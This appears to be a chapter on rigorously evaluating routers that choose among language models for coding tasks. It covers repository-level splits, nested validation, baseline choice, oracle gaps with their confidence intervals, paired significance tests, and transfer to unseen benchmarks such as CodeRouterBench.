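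Zhou and colleagues ran a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and restarted the task with the larger GLM-4.7 if the small one failed or ran out of time. They tried time limits of up to 120 minutes and reported the best result, which used 16.4% less GPU time than the large model alone. Tuning one setting on 466 tasks probably inflates the saving only slightly, especially since the best limit was the longest one they tried.

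The larger problem, which no split of the tasks would correct, is that the cascade runs the benchmark's own tests on the small model's patch to decide whether it has failed. A live system would not have those tests. With them, the cascade at the longest limit solves every task that either model solves, so its 73.4% is the oracle's score for the pair.

Zhou and colleagues also left out 34 tasks for which one of the models had no complete record. These included 7 of the 45 hard tasks but only 4 of the 194 easy ones, so the remaining set is slightly easier than the full benchmark.

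### A procedure for splitting the data

The builder should fix the split before running any candidate model. Someone who already has the results can try several random splits and keep the one that most favors the router, which is another form of selection optimism. Saving a dated list of task IDs, like the 100-task list in TwinRouterBench, makes the split easy to check. The builder should also state in advance how crashed runs will be counted. Counting them as failures and including their costs avoids the uneven losses in Zhou and colleagues' data.

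The builder needs validation tasks for every later choice, drawn from projects outside both the training set and the test set. If Sphinx, Matplotlib, seaborn and xarray form the test set, the builder can hold out SymPy from the remaining projects, fit each version of the router on the rest, and compare the versions on SymPy. Repeating the comparison with another project held out makes the choice less dependent on SymPy. This process, called nested validation, should cover the prompt, the candidate pool and λ as well as the router's own settings. The builder then refits the chosen version on all the non-test projects and scores it on the test set.

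The final test set should stay closed until the router's design is finished. Ideally, it contains newer tasks from projects used nowhere else in the work. Each time someone opens the set, a log should record the date, the router version, the score and any change that followed. If the builder changes the router because of a score on this set, the set has become validation data, and the next version needs a new final set.

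Regularly refreshed benchmarks can supply these tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), for example, lists 64 tasks from Haystack and 48 from Keras, two repositories that are not in SWE-bench Verified. The builder still has to remove any shared projects and check the dates. A benchmark designed for updates may have stopped receiving them. The LiveCodeBench release that Lee used ends in April 2025.

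### Do strict splits leave too little data?

Builders can object that a repository split wastes scarce and expensive results. With 12 projects, holding out a few leaves a small training set and a noisy test. Cross-validation by group answers part of this objection. The builder divides the projects into folds, holds out one fold at a time, and trains a new router on the others. One possible division of SWE-bench Verified is:

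| Held-out projects | Test tasks | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 269 |
| SymPy | 75 | 425 |
| Sphinx, Astropy | 66 | 434 |
| Matplotlib, scikit-learn, seaborn | 68 | 432 |
| xarray, pytest, Pylint, Requests, Flask | 60 | 440 |

Each task is then used for testing once, with a router built without any data from that task's project. The builder should report both the average over tasks, in which Django has 46% of the weight, and the average over projects. If the router leads only in the average over tasks, its advantage may come from Django alone.

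With nested validation, comparing 20 settings on four inner splits within each of the five folds takes 400 fits. That is easy for a nearest-neighbour router or a small classifier, because the outcome matrix already holds all the model results. A router like Becker and Garg's needs reinforcement learning for every fit, which makes 400 fits unrealistic, so a single repository split may have to suffice.

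Cross-validation uses the tasks efficiently, but they still come from only 12 projects. To cover more projects, the builder needs a broader collection. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) offers 10,169 tasks from 2,531 repositories, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports 152,161 Python tasks from 2,144 repositories after one of its filtering steps. Running Gemini 3 Pro once on all of Skywork-SWE would cost about $8,000 at the price per task that Son and colleagues paid.

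The builder does not need to run them all. Running one task from each of 500 repositories would cost about as much as running SWE-bench Verified and would cover 500 separate projects instead of 12. However, software developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Skywork-SWE relies on an automated check that runs the code, so the builder would have to spend some of the savings on auditing the labels.

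## Comparing the router with a fixed model and allowing for chance

A strict split gives a router a fair held-out score, but someone deciding whether to use the router also needs to know what simpler policies score on the same tasks and how much of any difference could be due to chance.

### The baselines a router needs

Five policies make useful comparisons, provided they use the same test tasks and candidate pool as the router.

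A router should at least beat random choice among the models. It can beat an even random choice just by favouring the stronger models, so the builder should also compare it with its own choices shuffled among the tasks.

Comparing the router with the best fixed model shows whether a team should route at all. The builder uses the training data to pick the fixed model and keeps the same model for the test.

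A lookup by task type, again built from training results, shows whether the router does more than tell types of task apart.

Comparing a more elaborate router with a plain nearest-neighbour router shows whether it improves on a search through past results. The gap between its score and the oracle's shows how much remains to be gained, though no real router can be expected to close that gap completely.

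Li and colleagues published most of these comparisons for two pools. One had 20 small open models, tested on 15 benchmarks, and the other had 13 leading models of 2025, tested on 10. They trained each router on 70% of the questions, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

| Policy | 20 small models | 13 large models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
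| Best fixed model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| One model per benchmark, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers beat the best fixed model by 3.9 and 2.6 points, but neither beat the lookup by benchmark.

The best router, Avengers-Pro, beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points across all ten benchmarks, and about 70% of that lead came from SWE-bench. GPT-5 was the best fixed model overall, but in this set-up it solved only 16.7% of SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3% and Avengers-Pro solved 35.2%. A rule that sent every SWE-bench task to Claude would have gained just as much as the router did there. A team that only fixes bugs should therefore compare the router with Claude, and it would see no gain in quality.

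### Choosing the best fixed model on the test set

Suppose three models each have a true success rate of 70% and succeed independently. On 100 test tasks, the top scorer will solve about 74 on average. A router with a true rate of 72% is better than all three, but on average it will score about two points below that top scorer.

Picking the baseline on the test set therefore biases the comparison against the router. Shihab and colleagues prove that it also makes the measured oracle gap too small on average. Luck in single runs is a separate source of error that raises the measured gap.

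In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved exactly 34.6% of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, so in any split, whichever model did better on the training tasks must have done worse on the test tasks. A lookup that chose between them on training data would have averaged at most 34.5% on the test tasks, while choosing the better model in hindsight gives 35.3%. Avengers-Pro beats the first figure by about one task in 150 and falls slightly short of the second.

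Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the effect on their five copies of one model. They compared a random mixture of the copies with the best single copy by coverage averaged over several thresholds. The mixture scored 0.015 lower than the copy that did best on the test set, but matched the copy that did best on validation data.

The main baseline should be the fixed model chosen on the training data, because a team without a router would also have to pick its model before seeing future tasks. The builder should also publish every fixed model's test score, so readers can see whether another model did better. The choice of baseline matters little when one model is clearly ahead. Li and colleagues picked GPT-5 in hindsight, but it led the next model by five points and would almost certainly have won on the training data too.

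Choosing the router's settings on the test set has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues report that Avengers-Pro can match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. They got this figure by testing 101 settings of the router and taking the cheapest one that was at least as accurate as GPT-5. On new tasks, a setting that only just matched GPT-5 could easily be less accurate.

### Many routers with almost the same score

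Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks of mostly general questions. They used the same data splits for every method and chose its settings using validation data. The average scores of the top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another, while the best configurations remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Lu and colleagues call this the routing plateau. Plain nearest-neighbour lookup had the second-highest average, 0.06 points behind the leader.

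The routers scored nearly the same despite making different choices. Some pairs chose different models for as many as 70% of the questions. Each router in a pair solved questions that the other missed, but these wins nearly cancelled out, so the typical difference in accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The lead over a fixed model can also be tiny. On RouterBench, one method scored exactly 80.27% with four of the six embedding models, almost certainly because it sent everything to the strongest model. The best method averaged 80.39%.

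More training helped only a little. Lu and colleagues raised the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it together with the router. These changes improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points but left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup matched their average with the same extra data and larger embedding model, but without the joint training.

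Their explanation is that routers learn which models are strong overall but seldom learn which model will solve a particular hard question. Questions that only a few models could answer made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the routers' shortfall from the oracle.

Some routers in Li and colleagues' study did worse than a fixed model. With the small models, RouterDC scored 61.3%, almost seven points below the best of those models. With the large models, HybridLLM and FrugalGPT scored 57.6% and 59.7%, well below GPT-5, though they cost less than half as much.

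The commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, averaged 49.7% on the nine benchmarks it could run. Always choosing GPT-5, one of the models available to the router, would have scored 65.6% on those nine. The test used OpenRouter's pool of models as of December 2025, so it is weak evidence about the current product, but it shows that a commercial router can score far below one of the models it can choose.

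This evidence has limits for coding work. Only 16 of the 5,000 test questions in Lu and colleagues' benchmark were coding tasks. Their routers received only the question, whereas Becker and Garg's router uses the code and Son and colleagues' cascade uses the cheap model's first few turns. Standard set-ups may also hide real differences between methods. For instance, Li and colleagues replaced RouterDC's original text encoder and had to rebuild parts of another router whose code was incomplete.

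Even so, a claim to beat other routers by one or two points deserves suspicion. Such a lead is about five to nine times the average distance between first and fifth place in Lu and colleagues' comparison. A router that uses new information might achieve it, but so might an ordinary router whose competitors had less tuning or a weaker pool of models. The quickest check is to give a nearest-neighbour router the same data and tuning effort and see whether it closes the gap. A lead of one or two points over a fixed model is less surprising, but chance or the choice of baseline could produce a lead that small.

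### What the pool offers and what the router can reach

A large oracle gap can make a router look worthwhile. In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues distinguished this gap from the largest gain any router could achieve from the information it sees, and from the gain a particular trained router achieves on held-out tasks.

Let R(m) be 1 if model m solves a task and 0 otherwise, let p* be the highest true success rate of any single model, and let Z be everything the router sees before it chooses. With E for the average over all tasks of the kind being studied,

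oracle gap = E[max over m of R(m)] − p*

best possible gain from Z = E[max over m of E(R(m) | Z)] − p*

trained router's gain = E[R(router's choice)] − p*

The trained router's gain cannot exceed the best possible gain from Z, which cannot exceed the oracle gap. The best possible gain is never negative, because a router can always ignore Z and use the best fixed model, but a trained router may do worse than that model. This ordering assumes that the baseline is the best fixed model. Against a weaker baseline, a router can seem to gain more than its information allows.

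For example, suppose a router's only input is whether a bug report contains an error trace, and half of the reports contain one. Suppose also that the models' successes are independent within each group.

| Policy | With a trace | Without a trace | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Best rule based on the trace | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Oracle | 94% | 80% | 87% |

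The oracle gap is 22 points, but a router can gain at most five. Better training cannot recover the other 17 points, because they depend on information the router does not receive. A router trained on too few tasks might learn the rule backwards and score 60%, a gain of minus five points.

In practice, nobody can calculate the best possible gain from a full bug report. If one router fails, the report may still contain useful information that another method could use. Shihab and colleagues give a way to bound this gain when Z is a short list of categories.

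#### An interval that allows for picking the best model

An ordinary confidence interval for the oracle gap may be too narrow if the evaluator picked the best fixed model from the same results. Shihab and colleagues' 95% interval allows for the choice in three steps:

1. Calculate a 97.5% interval for the oracle's true score.
2. Calculate an interval for every model in the pool, dividing the remaining 2.5% chance of error equally among them.
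3. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the oracle's lower limit. For the upper limit, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the oracle's upper limit.

They tested eight small models on four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the oracle scored 97.0% and the best model 87.3%, a gap of 9.7 points. The ordinary interval for the gap runs from 6.6 to 13.6 points. Under the wider interval, the oracle's true score could be as low as about 94% and the best model's as high as about 92%, so the gap could be as small as 1.6 points.

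| Benchmark | Questions | Oracle gap | Ordinary interval | Valid interval | Best router's gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 0.097 | 0.066–0.136 | 0.016–0.181 | 0.014 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 0.280 | 0.230–0.334 | 0.162–0.393 | 0.026 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 0.200 | 0.147–0.262 | 0.041–0.356 | 0.015 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 300 | 0.307 | 0.255–0.362 | 0.181–0.426 | 0.023 | 7.6% |

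The valid interval is deliberately cautious. A builder can get a narrower one by choosing the best model on half of the tasks and measuring the gap over that model on the other half. In a pilot with four models and 150 ARC-Challenge questions, the cautious interval ran from 0 to 22.5 points, so it could not rule out a gap of zero. The split version used only 75 questions to measure the gap, but its interval ran from 6.6 to 23.2 points. That gap is over the model the builder chose, which is the one a team would actually use.

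The routers' gains are much less certain than the oracle gaps. Each gain is only three to eight questions per benchmark and is the best result among many routers. Shihab and colleagues calculated an interval for the gain of the best of 11 policies named in advance, including the strongest router. Its lower limit was zero on all four benchmarks, so the data cannot show that any of these policies beats the best fixed model. None of the four benchmarks tests coding.

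### How much of the oracle gap is noise?

These intervals account for the choice of questions but not for random variation in the models' answers. That was reasonable for Shihab and colleagues, who used settings that make a model give the same answer each time. But most coding agents vary from run to run, and researchers disagree about how much of the oracle gap this variation explains.

A September 2026 study of vision-language models by Cakiroglu and colleagues suggests that noise can explain most of the gap. Shuffling the answers among five copies of one model still left 0.096 of the 0.113 gap, and about 7% of shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the original. Lu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. When they switched to majority labels based on ten answers per model, the oracle's lead over the best router fell only from 14.3 points to 13.3.

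Neither result settles the question. Cakiroglu and colleagues' test could miss real specialisation. In simulations, it detected a true gap of about five points only half the time with 16 answers per problem, and 90% of the time with 64.

Lu and colleagues kept the best router's old score instead of rescoring it with the new labels. Majority labels also don't remove all the luck from the oracle's score. If nine models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, the chance that at least one is right in six or more of ten attempts is about 80%. The oracle would usually get credit for that question, though no router could answer it correctly more than 40% of the time.

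Chen measured the luck more directly, using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. Chen compared the oracle with a perfect router, which chooses using every model's success rate but without access to the answers. The oracle scored 0.4 points higher on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 3.5 higher on MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 5.1 higher on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

Chen also points out that the share of the gap between a router and the oracle that is due to luck depends on the router. Suppose the oracle scores 90% and five of those points come from luck. Luck then accounts for a quarter of the gap for a router that scores 70%, and half for one that scores 80%.

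The results differ mostly because the pools of models differ. Five copies of one model are unlikely to specialise, so nearly all of their apparent differences should be noise. Lu and colleagues' nine models came from several companies and included one with about 4 billion parameters, several much larger general models and one specialised in code. Such models have differences in knowledge that persist from run to run.

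Cakiroglu and colleagues found the same pattern within their own study. When they trained copies more heavily on different datasets, the gap was 0.054, and shuffling reproduced only 0.032 of it. Chance can add most to the gap on questions that models answer correctly only some of the time, such as the geometry problems, where average success rates were about 36%.

A coding pool could fall anywhere between these cases. Two versions of one company's model may behave much like the five copies, while models from different companies may have stable differences. The builder has to measure how stable the differences are by running the pool several times on some of the tasks. A router may be unable to exploit even stable differences. With the specialised copies, only one of the 36 router comparisons had an interval entirely above zero.

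### 75 tasks against 74

Suppose a router solves 75 of 100 test tasks and the best fixed model solves 74. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) = 0.062

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from 11 points in the fixed model's favour to 13 in the router's.

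But both policies attempted the same tasks, and a task that both solve or both fail cannot favour either. A paired comparison uses this fact. Suppose the two get different results on 11 tasks:

| | Fixed model solved | Fixed model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Router solved | 69 | 6 |
| Router failed | 5 | 20 |

If b tasks favour the router and c favour the fixed model, the standard error of the difference on n tasks is

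√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 6, c = 5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.033. The interval now runs from −5.5 to +7.5 points, which is almost half as wide but still includes a sizeable loss.

Shihab and colleagues use McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements could be the result of fair coin flips. A split of six to five easily could be. With 11 disagreements, the router would need to win at least ten, a lead of nine points, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

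The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of g is about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two policies get different results. For a gain of two points and d = 0.11, this gives about 2,150 tasks. An unpaired comparison would need about 7,350.

| Share of tasks with different results | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
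| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 11% | 8,600 | 2,150 | 530 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

A test on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could therefore detect a gain of about four points at d = 0.11. The oracle gap in Becker and Garg's matrix was 5.6 points, so a router would have to recover most of it for the test to reliably detect a gain in quality.

The calculation is somewhat optimistic. When the evaluator replays recorded results, the router and the fixed model get the same result wherever the router picks that model. In separate live runs, the same model may succeed in one run and fail in the other, which adds disagreements. Even with settings meant to prevent such changes, 5.37% of the results in Lee's matrix changed between runs. 2,150 tasks from 12 projects would also provide less information than 2,150 independent tasks.

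Testing many routers requires a further correction. On one benchmark with 9,291 test questions, Lu and colleagues found that one of the top five methods led another by 0.23 points, with a paired interval of 0.03 to 0.42. This lead would be significant on its own, but it was not after they corrected for the number of pairs they had compared.

Most coding routers are claimed to lower cost at the same quality, and testing such a claim takes just as many tasks. A score of 75 against 74 does not show that two policies are equally good, because the paired interval includes the possibility that the router is five points worse. The builder should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the largest loss in the interval is smaller than that. If the limit is two points and the policies are equally good, an 80% chance of passing this check again takes about 2,150 tasks. The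 saving is usually easier to establish, since a router that halves the bill will do so on almost any large sample of tasks.

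## Testing the router on benchmarks it has never seen

A router can beat every baseline on held-out tasks and still fail at a different kind of work, because the held-out tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Even when the benchmark is split by repository, both sets have similar task lengths and description styles, and the same harness ran the models. Testing on a different benchmark changes all of these at once, so it shows whether the router's rules work outside the benchmark it was trained on.

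### Choosing the second benchmark

The second benchmark should come from a different source and contain tasks of a different form and length. SWE-bench Lite adds little to SWE-bench Verified, since both are subsets of SWE-bench. Repository bugs are a harder test for a router trained on contest problems, as are new features or command-line work for one trained on bug fixes.

A builder who can run two tests can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The first test might use bug fixes from other projects, and the second a different kind of task. A drop in score on the first test suggests that the router relied on details of the old projects. If the score drops only on the second, the new kind of task is the more likely cause.

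The candidate pool, the prices and the charge for a failed task should be the same in both tests. If a new model joins the pool between tests, nobody can tell whether the router or the pool caused the change in score. Every model should also run in the same harness, with the same step limit.

Before seeing any results, the builder should choose the benchmark and freeze the router, including λ, the escalation threshold and any default model. Trying five benchmarks and reporting only the most favourable result would reintroduce selection optimism.

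### Agent-as-a-Router and CodeRouterBench

*Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2026) tested coding routers in this way. Its benchmark, CodeRouterBench, records how eight models did on short, single-turn tasks in nine categories, such as code completion, bug fixing and test generation. The routers trained on 7,080 of these tasks and were tested on another 2,919 held-out tasks from the same categories.

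A separate set contains agentic programming tasks, in which a model works through a repository over many steps. These tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and three newer benchmarks, and no router trained on them. The short bug-fixing tasks include some from SWE-bench Lite, so the separation is imperfect, but Zhou and colleagues removed agentic tasks whose descriptions closely matched the training data.

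| Policy | Similar tasks | Agentic tasks | Cost of agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (from RouteLLM) | 46.2% | 8.9% | $9.50 |
| Small neural network on word frequencies | 47.0% | 13.4% | $11.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% | $9.86 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 19.6% | $16.79 |
| BERT classifier (from RouteLLM) | 47.2% | 21.4% | $16.48 |
| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% | $36.76 |
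| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 55.4% | $74.81 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% | $89.28 |
| ACRouter, which learns during the test | 50.0% | 62.5% | $52.97 |
| Oracle | 57.0% | 75.9% | $32.71 |

The five light routers at the top of the table beat Opus by two to three points on the held-out test of similar tasks, at less than a quarter of its cost. That test did not predict their results on the agentic tasks, where all five scored below random choice.

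#### 176 tasks or 112?

The paper reports 176 agentic tasks, but most of its percentages fit only 112. Opus's 57.14% is 64 out of 112, and no whole number out of 176 gives that figure. Subtracting the 9,999 short tasks from the paper's total of 10,111 also leaves 112.

The regret column supports the same conclusion. Regret here is the total shortfall from the oracle's score, where each solved task adds one point and each dollar spent subtracts a tenth of a point. Always using Opus gives a regret of 26.7 over 112 tasks, which matches the printed figure, but would give 38.7 over 176 tasks.

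The best light router trails Opus by 36 points, and the standard error of its score is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less certain that the best two light routers are worse than random choice, since they solved only 11 and 13 fewer tasks than random choice did.

#### Overfitting, or the wrong models for long tasks?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the light routers overfitted to the training distribution. That is fair in the broad sense that their rules did not carry over. But the rules worked on 2,919 new tasks of the same kind, so the routers had not simply memorised the training tasks. The short tasks also contained little information about which models can handle long ones.

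Choosing the wrong model lowered the score much more on the agentic tasks than on the training tasks. The eight models' average scores ranged from 36.0% to 42.9% on the training tasks and from 2.7% to 75.0% on the agentic tasks. Qwen3-Max trailed Opus by less than four points on the training tasks and by 48 on the agentic ones.

The light routers also tended to choose models that were weak at agentic work. The matrix factorisation router solved 10 of the 112 tasks for $9.50, and Qwen3-Max alone solved 10 for $9.58, so the router probably sent almost every task to Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max was a good choice for some short tasks. In the training data, it scored 82.7% on test generation, compared with 39.2% for Opus.

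Most of the weaker models' failures were failures to produce a patch that could be applied to the code. Qwen3-Max produced one on only 22 tasks, compared with 89 for Opus. Among patches that did apply, those from Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed the tests 70% to 72% of the time, and those from MiniMax-M2.7 passed 80% of the time. The weaker models' patches probably came from easier tasks, which would inflate their pass rates. Even so, the main problem seems to have been that routers sent long tasks to models that could not finish them.

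Those models might have solved more tasks in another harness, and the same routing choices could then have scored much higher. Kimi K2.5 solved 18.8% of the tasks here, 38 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. On NS and colleagues' fresh Python bugs, it solved slightly more than Opus did. The two tests used different tasks, and Zhou and colleagues stopped each run after 40 steps instead of the usual 250. The step limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Kimi averaged only 12 model calls per task.

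A variant of the shuffling test can measure how much of such a collapse comes from the mix of models. The builder assigns the new tasks to models at random, in the same shares that the router used on the old tasks. If this random assignment scores badly, the old mix does not suit the new work. If the router scores even lower than the random assignment, its choices on the new tasks made the result worse. Zhou and colleagues do not report the shares, so nobody can do this calculation from the paper.

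A router could have avoided most of the loss without any knowledge of agentic tasks. Opus had the highest average score on the training data, so a router that sent unfamiliar tasks to Opus would have scored 57.1%, 36 to 48 points more than the light routers.

The fine-tuned Qwen router, which trained on the same short tasks, did not collapse. But it cost 84% as much as always using Opus, so it must have sent much of the work to expensive models.

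#### The router that learns during the test

ACRouter, the adaptive router that Zhou and colleagues propose, chooses a model for each task by combining the fine-tuned Qwen model's vote with fixed rules and the results of the ten most similar past tasks. After the chosen model answers, a verifier checks whether the code parses, runs and passes any tests included in the task description. The verifier does not use the hidden tests. ACRouter stores the verifier's score and uses it on later tasks.

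By the end of the agentic set, ACRouter had received feedback from many agentic tasks, while the light routers had received none. Its 62.5% score therefore measures how quickly it adapts, and can't be compared with their scores to judge how well training carried over to agentic tasks. The score is still useful to a team whose live system can supply the same feedback.

Feedback alone did not produce the result, since two simpler routers that learned from the true grades during the test reached only 46.4% and 49.8%. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 62 tasks without feedback, so the rest of ACRouter's design added eight more.

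ACRouter solved six more tasks than Opus at 41% lower cost. The saving is large, but the six-task lead could be due to chance. Under McNemar's test, it would be significant at the 5% level only if ACRouter solved every task that Opus solved. If ACRouter alone solved seven tasks and Opus alone solved one, the difference would not be significant.

In a later run, GPT-5.4, one of the models in ACRouter's pool, solved 75.0% of the agentic tasks on its own for $41.04, a higher score at a lower cost than ACRouter's. The comparison isn't exact, because the router and oracle scores still use an earlier GPT-5.4 run, and the appendix gives the new result as 132 out of 176 tasks. A builder with only the training data would also have picked Opus as the fixed model, since it led GPT-5.4 there by 42.9% to 41.2%. But a team that had both ACRouter's result and the new GPT-5.4 result would have little reason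 to choose ACRouter for this work.

ACRouter's lead on the similar tasks is doubtful too. It beat a lookup table that assigns one model to each category by 2.5 points. The table assigned GLM-5 to algorithm design and bug fixing, but about 14.5% of GLM-5's results were missing and counted as failures. GLM-5's algorithm design score fell from 47.2% on the training tasks to 26.5% on the test. Without GLM-5, the table would have used the runners-up from the training data, Qwen3.5-Plus and Opus, and scored about 50%, the same as ACRouter.

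### Tests outside CodeRouterBench

#### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) trained routers on all but one benchmark and tested them on the one left out. They used two collections of mostly general questions: RouterBench, which supplied 34,771 questions from seven benchmarks, and SPROUT, which supplied 43,887 from six benchmarks, with results for 13 models.

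When routers were scored on accuracy alone, none beat the best fixed model on benchmarks left out of their training data, in either collection. On SPROUT, a nearest-neighbour router led the fixed model by 2.3 points (86.7% to 84.3%) when its training data included every benchmark, but trailed by 4.1 points (80.4% to 84.5%) when the tested benchmark was left out. On RouterBench, several routers scored exactly the same as the fixed model, 79.21%, which suggests that they always chose it.

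Routers did better when the score included cost. Torti and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each dollar spent and averaged the scores over 13 penalty rates. Their best simple router measures how closely a new question resembles each training benchmark, then averages each model's results on those benchmarks, giving more weight to the benchmarks the question resembles most. It scored 0.716 on RouterBench and 0.777 on SPROUT, while the fixed model scored 0.662 and 0.758.

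Part of this lead comes from a weak baseline, because the fixed model chosen on the training benchmarks was sometimes a poor choice for the benchmark left out. When the training data included every benchmark, the chosen fixed model averaged about 0.699 on RouterBench and 0.787 on SPROUT. The router beats that stronger baseline by 1.6 points on RouterBench and trails it by one point on SPROUT. A team facing unfamiliar work would not have the data to make that better choice, so the router's larger lead is real for such a team, but much of it comes from avoiding a poor fixed model.

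The study also suggests why routers that search for similar questions fail. With an ordinary text embedding, the nearest neighbours of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K came mainly from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When Torti and colleagues used the internal state of a language model instead, the neighbours came mainly from benchmarks with free-form answers. The change raised the nearest-neighbour router's score from 0.41 to 0.57 on GSM8K and from 0.53 to 0.57 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises and the only dedicated coding benchmark in the study.

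A coding router could make the same kind of mistake, because a bug report from a large repository uses much of the same vocabulary as a short debugging exercise but requires quite different work.

#### Where routers transferred well

Transfer is easier when the training data include a task similar to the new one. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced RouterXBench, a test for routers that decide whether a small model or GPT-5 should answer a question. They measured how often a router gives a higher difficulty score to a question the small model gets wrong than to one it gets right. Random guessing would score 50%.

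Their own router, which reads the small model's internal state, scored 68.7% on familiar datasets and 65.5% on unseen ones. A router based on text embeddings fell from 59.5% to 55.2%. The mix of training data mattered a lot. A version trained only on general instructions scored 58.0% on an unseen mathematics set. Adding a different mathematics set to its training raised this to 72.6%. None of the datasets tests coding, and the full training mix covers the same kinds of data as the unseen ones.

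In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their router, BaRP, transferred to code without any coding tasks in training. During training, BaRP receives only the result of the model it chooses, as a live router would. The researchers trained it on five tasks covering arithmetic, general knowledge, science questions and everyday reasoning, and tested it on three others.

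| Policy | MBPP (code) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | HotpotQA (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 34.4% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| RouterDC | 39.1% | 69.6% | 25.0% |
| GraphRouter | 64.3% | 70.9% | 22.2% |
| BaRP | 68.2% | 83.7% | 46.3% |
| Largest model | 68.6% | 84.0% | 40.9% |

BaRP almost matched the largest model on code, and its average cost across all eight tasks was one seventh as high. It beat the largest model only on HotpotQA, which resembles one of its training tasks. The code result is encouraging but narrow, because each MBPP exercise requires only one short function. The routers in CodeRouterBench also did well on short tasks.

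#### Spending too much on easy tasks

An unfamiliar benchmark can also show whether a router wastes money by sending easy tasks to a strong model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) built the DSC benchmark partly from tasks so easy that a weak model answers them as well as a strong one, and counted how many of these each router sent to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple maths |
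|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% |

The first three routers come from RouteLLM and chose between GPT-4o and a small open model. The two commercial routers chose between other pairs, so the table does not rank all five fairly. It also shows only where the routers sent the tasks, and a different threshold would change the shares. But the routers that sent nearly 100% of the tasks to the strong model saved almost nothing on this kind of work, which did not need a strong model.

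The easy tasks were more similar to the routers' training data than an older benchmark on which they had seemed to work well, so the similarity measure that Ong and colleagues proposed would not have revealed the problem. A second benchmark should include both easy and hard tasks, because a router that sends all code to the strongest model will look excellent on hard tasks alone.

### Leave-one-benchmark-out evaluation

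A single second benchmark may happen to suit the router or not. A builder with results from several benchmarks can leave out each in turn, as Torti and colleagues did:

1. Collect outcome matrices for the same candidate pool on every benchmark, and remove tasks that appear in more than one.
2. Set one benchmark aside.
3. Choose the router's settings by nested validation on the remaining benchmarks, leaving out each of those in turn.
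4. Choose the best fixed model from the remaining benchmarks too.
5. Refit the router on all the remaining benchmarks, then score it and the fixed model once on the benchmark set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other benchmark.
7. For comparison, train the router again with part of each benchmark included and score it on the rest of that benchmark. This gives the in-distribution score.

Step 3 takes many fits, as it does in a split by repository. For their neural network, Torti and colleagues saved time by leaving out only two of the benchmarks in that step.

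The invented results below show how to report such a test.

| Benchmark left out | Tasks | In-distribution score | Score when left out | Drop | Fixed model | Lead over fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 500 | 72 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 0 |
| Contest problems | 300 | 66 | 64 | 2 | 58 | +6 |
| Command-line work | 100 | 58 | 41 | 17 | 55 | −14 |
| New features | 100 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 45 | 0 |
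| Average over tasks | | 66.2 | 62.8 | 3.4 | 62.4 | +0.4 |
| Average over benchmarks | | 60.5 | 55.0 | 5.5 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| Worst case | | | | 17 | | −14 |

The router appears slightly better than the fixed model when every task has equal weight and two points worse when every benchmark does. Neither average shows that it fails badly at command-line work. The drop also doesn't measure the router's lead over the fixed model. A large drop may be harmless if the router still beats that model, while a small drop isn't reassuring if the router never did. A second table should give the costs in the same form.

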